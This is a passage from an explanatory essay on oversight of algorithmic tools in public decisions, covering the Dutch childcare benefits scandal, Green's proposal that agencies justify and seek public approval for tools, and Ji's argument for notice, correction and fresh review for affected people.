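Once officials suspected a family, they asked for proof of its childcare costs. If a signature was missing, or the parents had paid slightly less than their required share, the administration could reclaim the entire benefit for the year. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 of their own contribution might have to repay the full amount. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which made them ineligible for ordinary repayment plans.

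Parents had a right to object and then go to court, but objections could wait a very long time. The administration often failed to tell parents what was missing from their files or to give the courts complete files. Parents also didn't know a model might have selected them, so they couldn't question the selection. Above all, until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted that the law required full repayment, so a parent who proved that the mistake was tiny would still lose.

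In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of one agency's customers as disproportionate. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the model's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax administration €2.75 million. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and criticised the legislature and the courts as well as the government. The cabinet resigned the following month, but the same prime minister returned to office after the election. The government offered wronged parents at least €30,000 each.

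Article 22 might not have helped, because an official examined each flagged file. The SCHUFA judgment might have helped a parent who could show that the score largely determined the outcome, but the parent would first have had to learn of the score. A fairer or more accurate model would not have been enough either, because it would have flagged more parents who had made real mistakes, and the repayment rule would have ruined them too. Parents needed to be able to challenge the rule itself, but for years the courts rejected those challenges.

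### Making the institution justify the tool

Because reviewers often miss errors, Green would shift the burden from the person who uses a tool to the agency that adopts it. Under this "institutional oversight", an agency would have to justify a tool in writing and get public approval before using it for high-stakes decisions.

The justification begins with whether the tool should be used in the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition, arguing that greater accuracy wouldn't make them just. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. A trustworthy tool has passed rigorous tests for the task, and outsiders can inspect its code and training data.

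| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy tool | Mainly or only the tool decides | Mainly or only people decide |

Green therefore accepts full automation in some cases. Software alone could renew an uncontested bus pass, for example. If people are to work with the tool, the agency must also show that they can. Green suggests testing how well people work with it, first with members of the public, who are easier to recruit, and then with the professionals who would use it. The agency would adopt the tool only if decisions improved and people could provide the oversight expected of them, and it would keep monitoring afterwards.

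The public or an elected body would then review the report. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on the proposed use and its effects, and the council discusses it at an open meeting. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans, invite comments and explain how they responded.

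This would make it harder for a police chief to blame a detective, since the chief would already have signed a statement that detectives could catch the system's errors. It would also require many cases. Suppose staff decide 15% of cases wrongly and an agency hopes a tool will reduce this to 12%. The agency would need about 2,000 cases with the tool and 2,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. An office with 500 cases a year would need eight years. Small offices could pool their results, but Green also warns that staff respond differently to the same tool in different places.

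Waiting can also cause harm. If the Colorado estimates are right, children whose teams worked without the score had about four more injury admissions per 100 children than they would have had with it. Laboratory tests might have missed that benefit, which showed up in hospital records. A sensible version of Green's plan would let an agency move from laboratory tests to a limited randomised trial, with approval for the trial only. The agency would then learn from real cases while it could still withdraw the tool.

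Public approval has weaknesses, and Green calls broad participation an open challenge. Boston's School Committee unanimously approved the aims of the new timetable, but parents revolted when they saw the times. Families under investigation for neglect are few, often poor and unlikely to speak at a council meeting. Approval could also give an agency a new way to avoid responsibility, because it could answer every complaint by pointing to the vote. That would be harder if approval expired after two years unless the agency produced new results.

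### What the affected person can do

Most research on oversight examines whether the judge or caseworker used the system well. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that researchers should also examine whether the person subject to the judgment has room to understand, question and reshape it. For a family reported to a hotline, that requires at least three things.

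People affected by a decision have to learn that the agency used AI. Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them, and the changes agreed in May 2026 set fixed dates for this duty, according to Digital Policy Alert. Immediate notice isn't always safe, because telling a family that somebody has reported them could warn an abuser or expose the caller. A county could wait until it closes the case or notify an independent advocate instead, but it would still eventually have to tell the families it never visits.

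People affected by a decision also need to see the record and correct it. The GDPR gives them a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but a correction doesn't by itself undo a decision that relied on the data. The agency has to run the score again and reconsider the decision. It should also check where else it sent the data, since a false report of violence may have reached a school or a court.

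A family that contests a decision needs a fresh one. An official who starts from the same score and summary will probably reach the same answer, so the new decision should go to someone who hasn't seen the first one and who has time to hear the family and the power to change the outcome. If the decision stopped a benefit, the agency could keep paying until the review is over. Some money would go to people who were never entitled to it, but a wrongly accused parent wouldn't lose their home while waiting.

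Ji notes that recourse usually begins only after someone has chosen what the system will predict. A parent may be able to show that her file is wrong but still have no way to argue that a prediction of foster care is a poor reason for a visit. An individual appeal also cannot reveal a pattern such as the under-scoring of Black patients in American hospitals, which researchers found only by comparing thousands of records. To find such patterns, regulators, researchers and groups acting for many people need access to the system.

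Agencies can also learn more from the appeals they lose. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly. Ten of those 100 people appeal and nine win. If the office corrects only those nine refusals, 91 people remain wrongly refused, and it has a record of only nine mistakes. If it finds that six of the nine refusals relied on the same outdated income file, it can reopen any others that relied on it without waiting for complaints.
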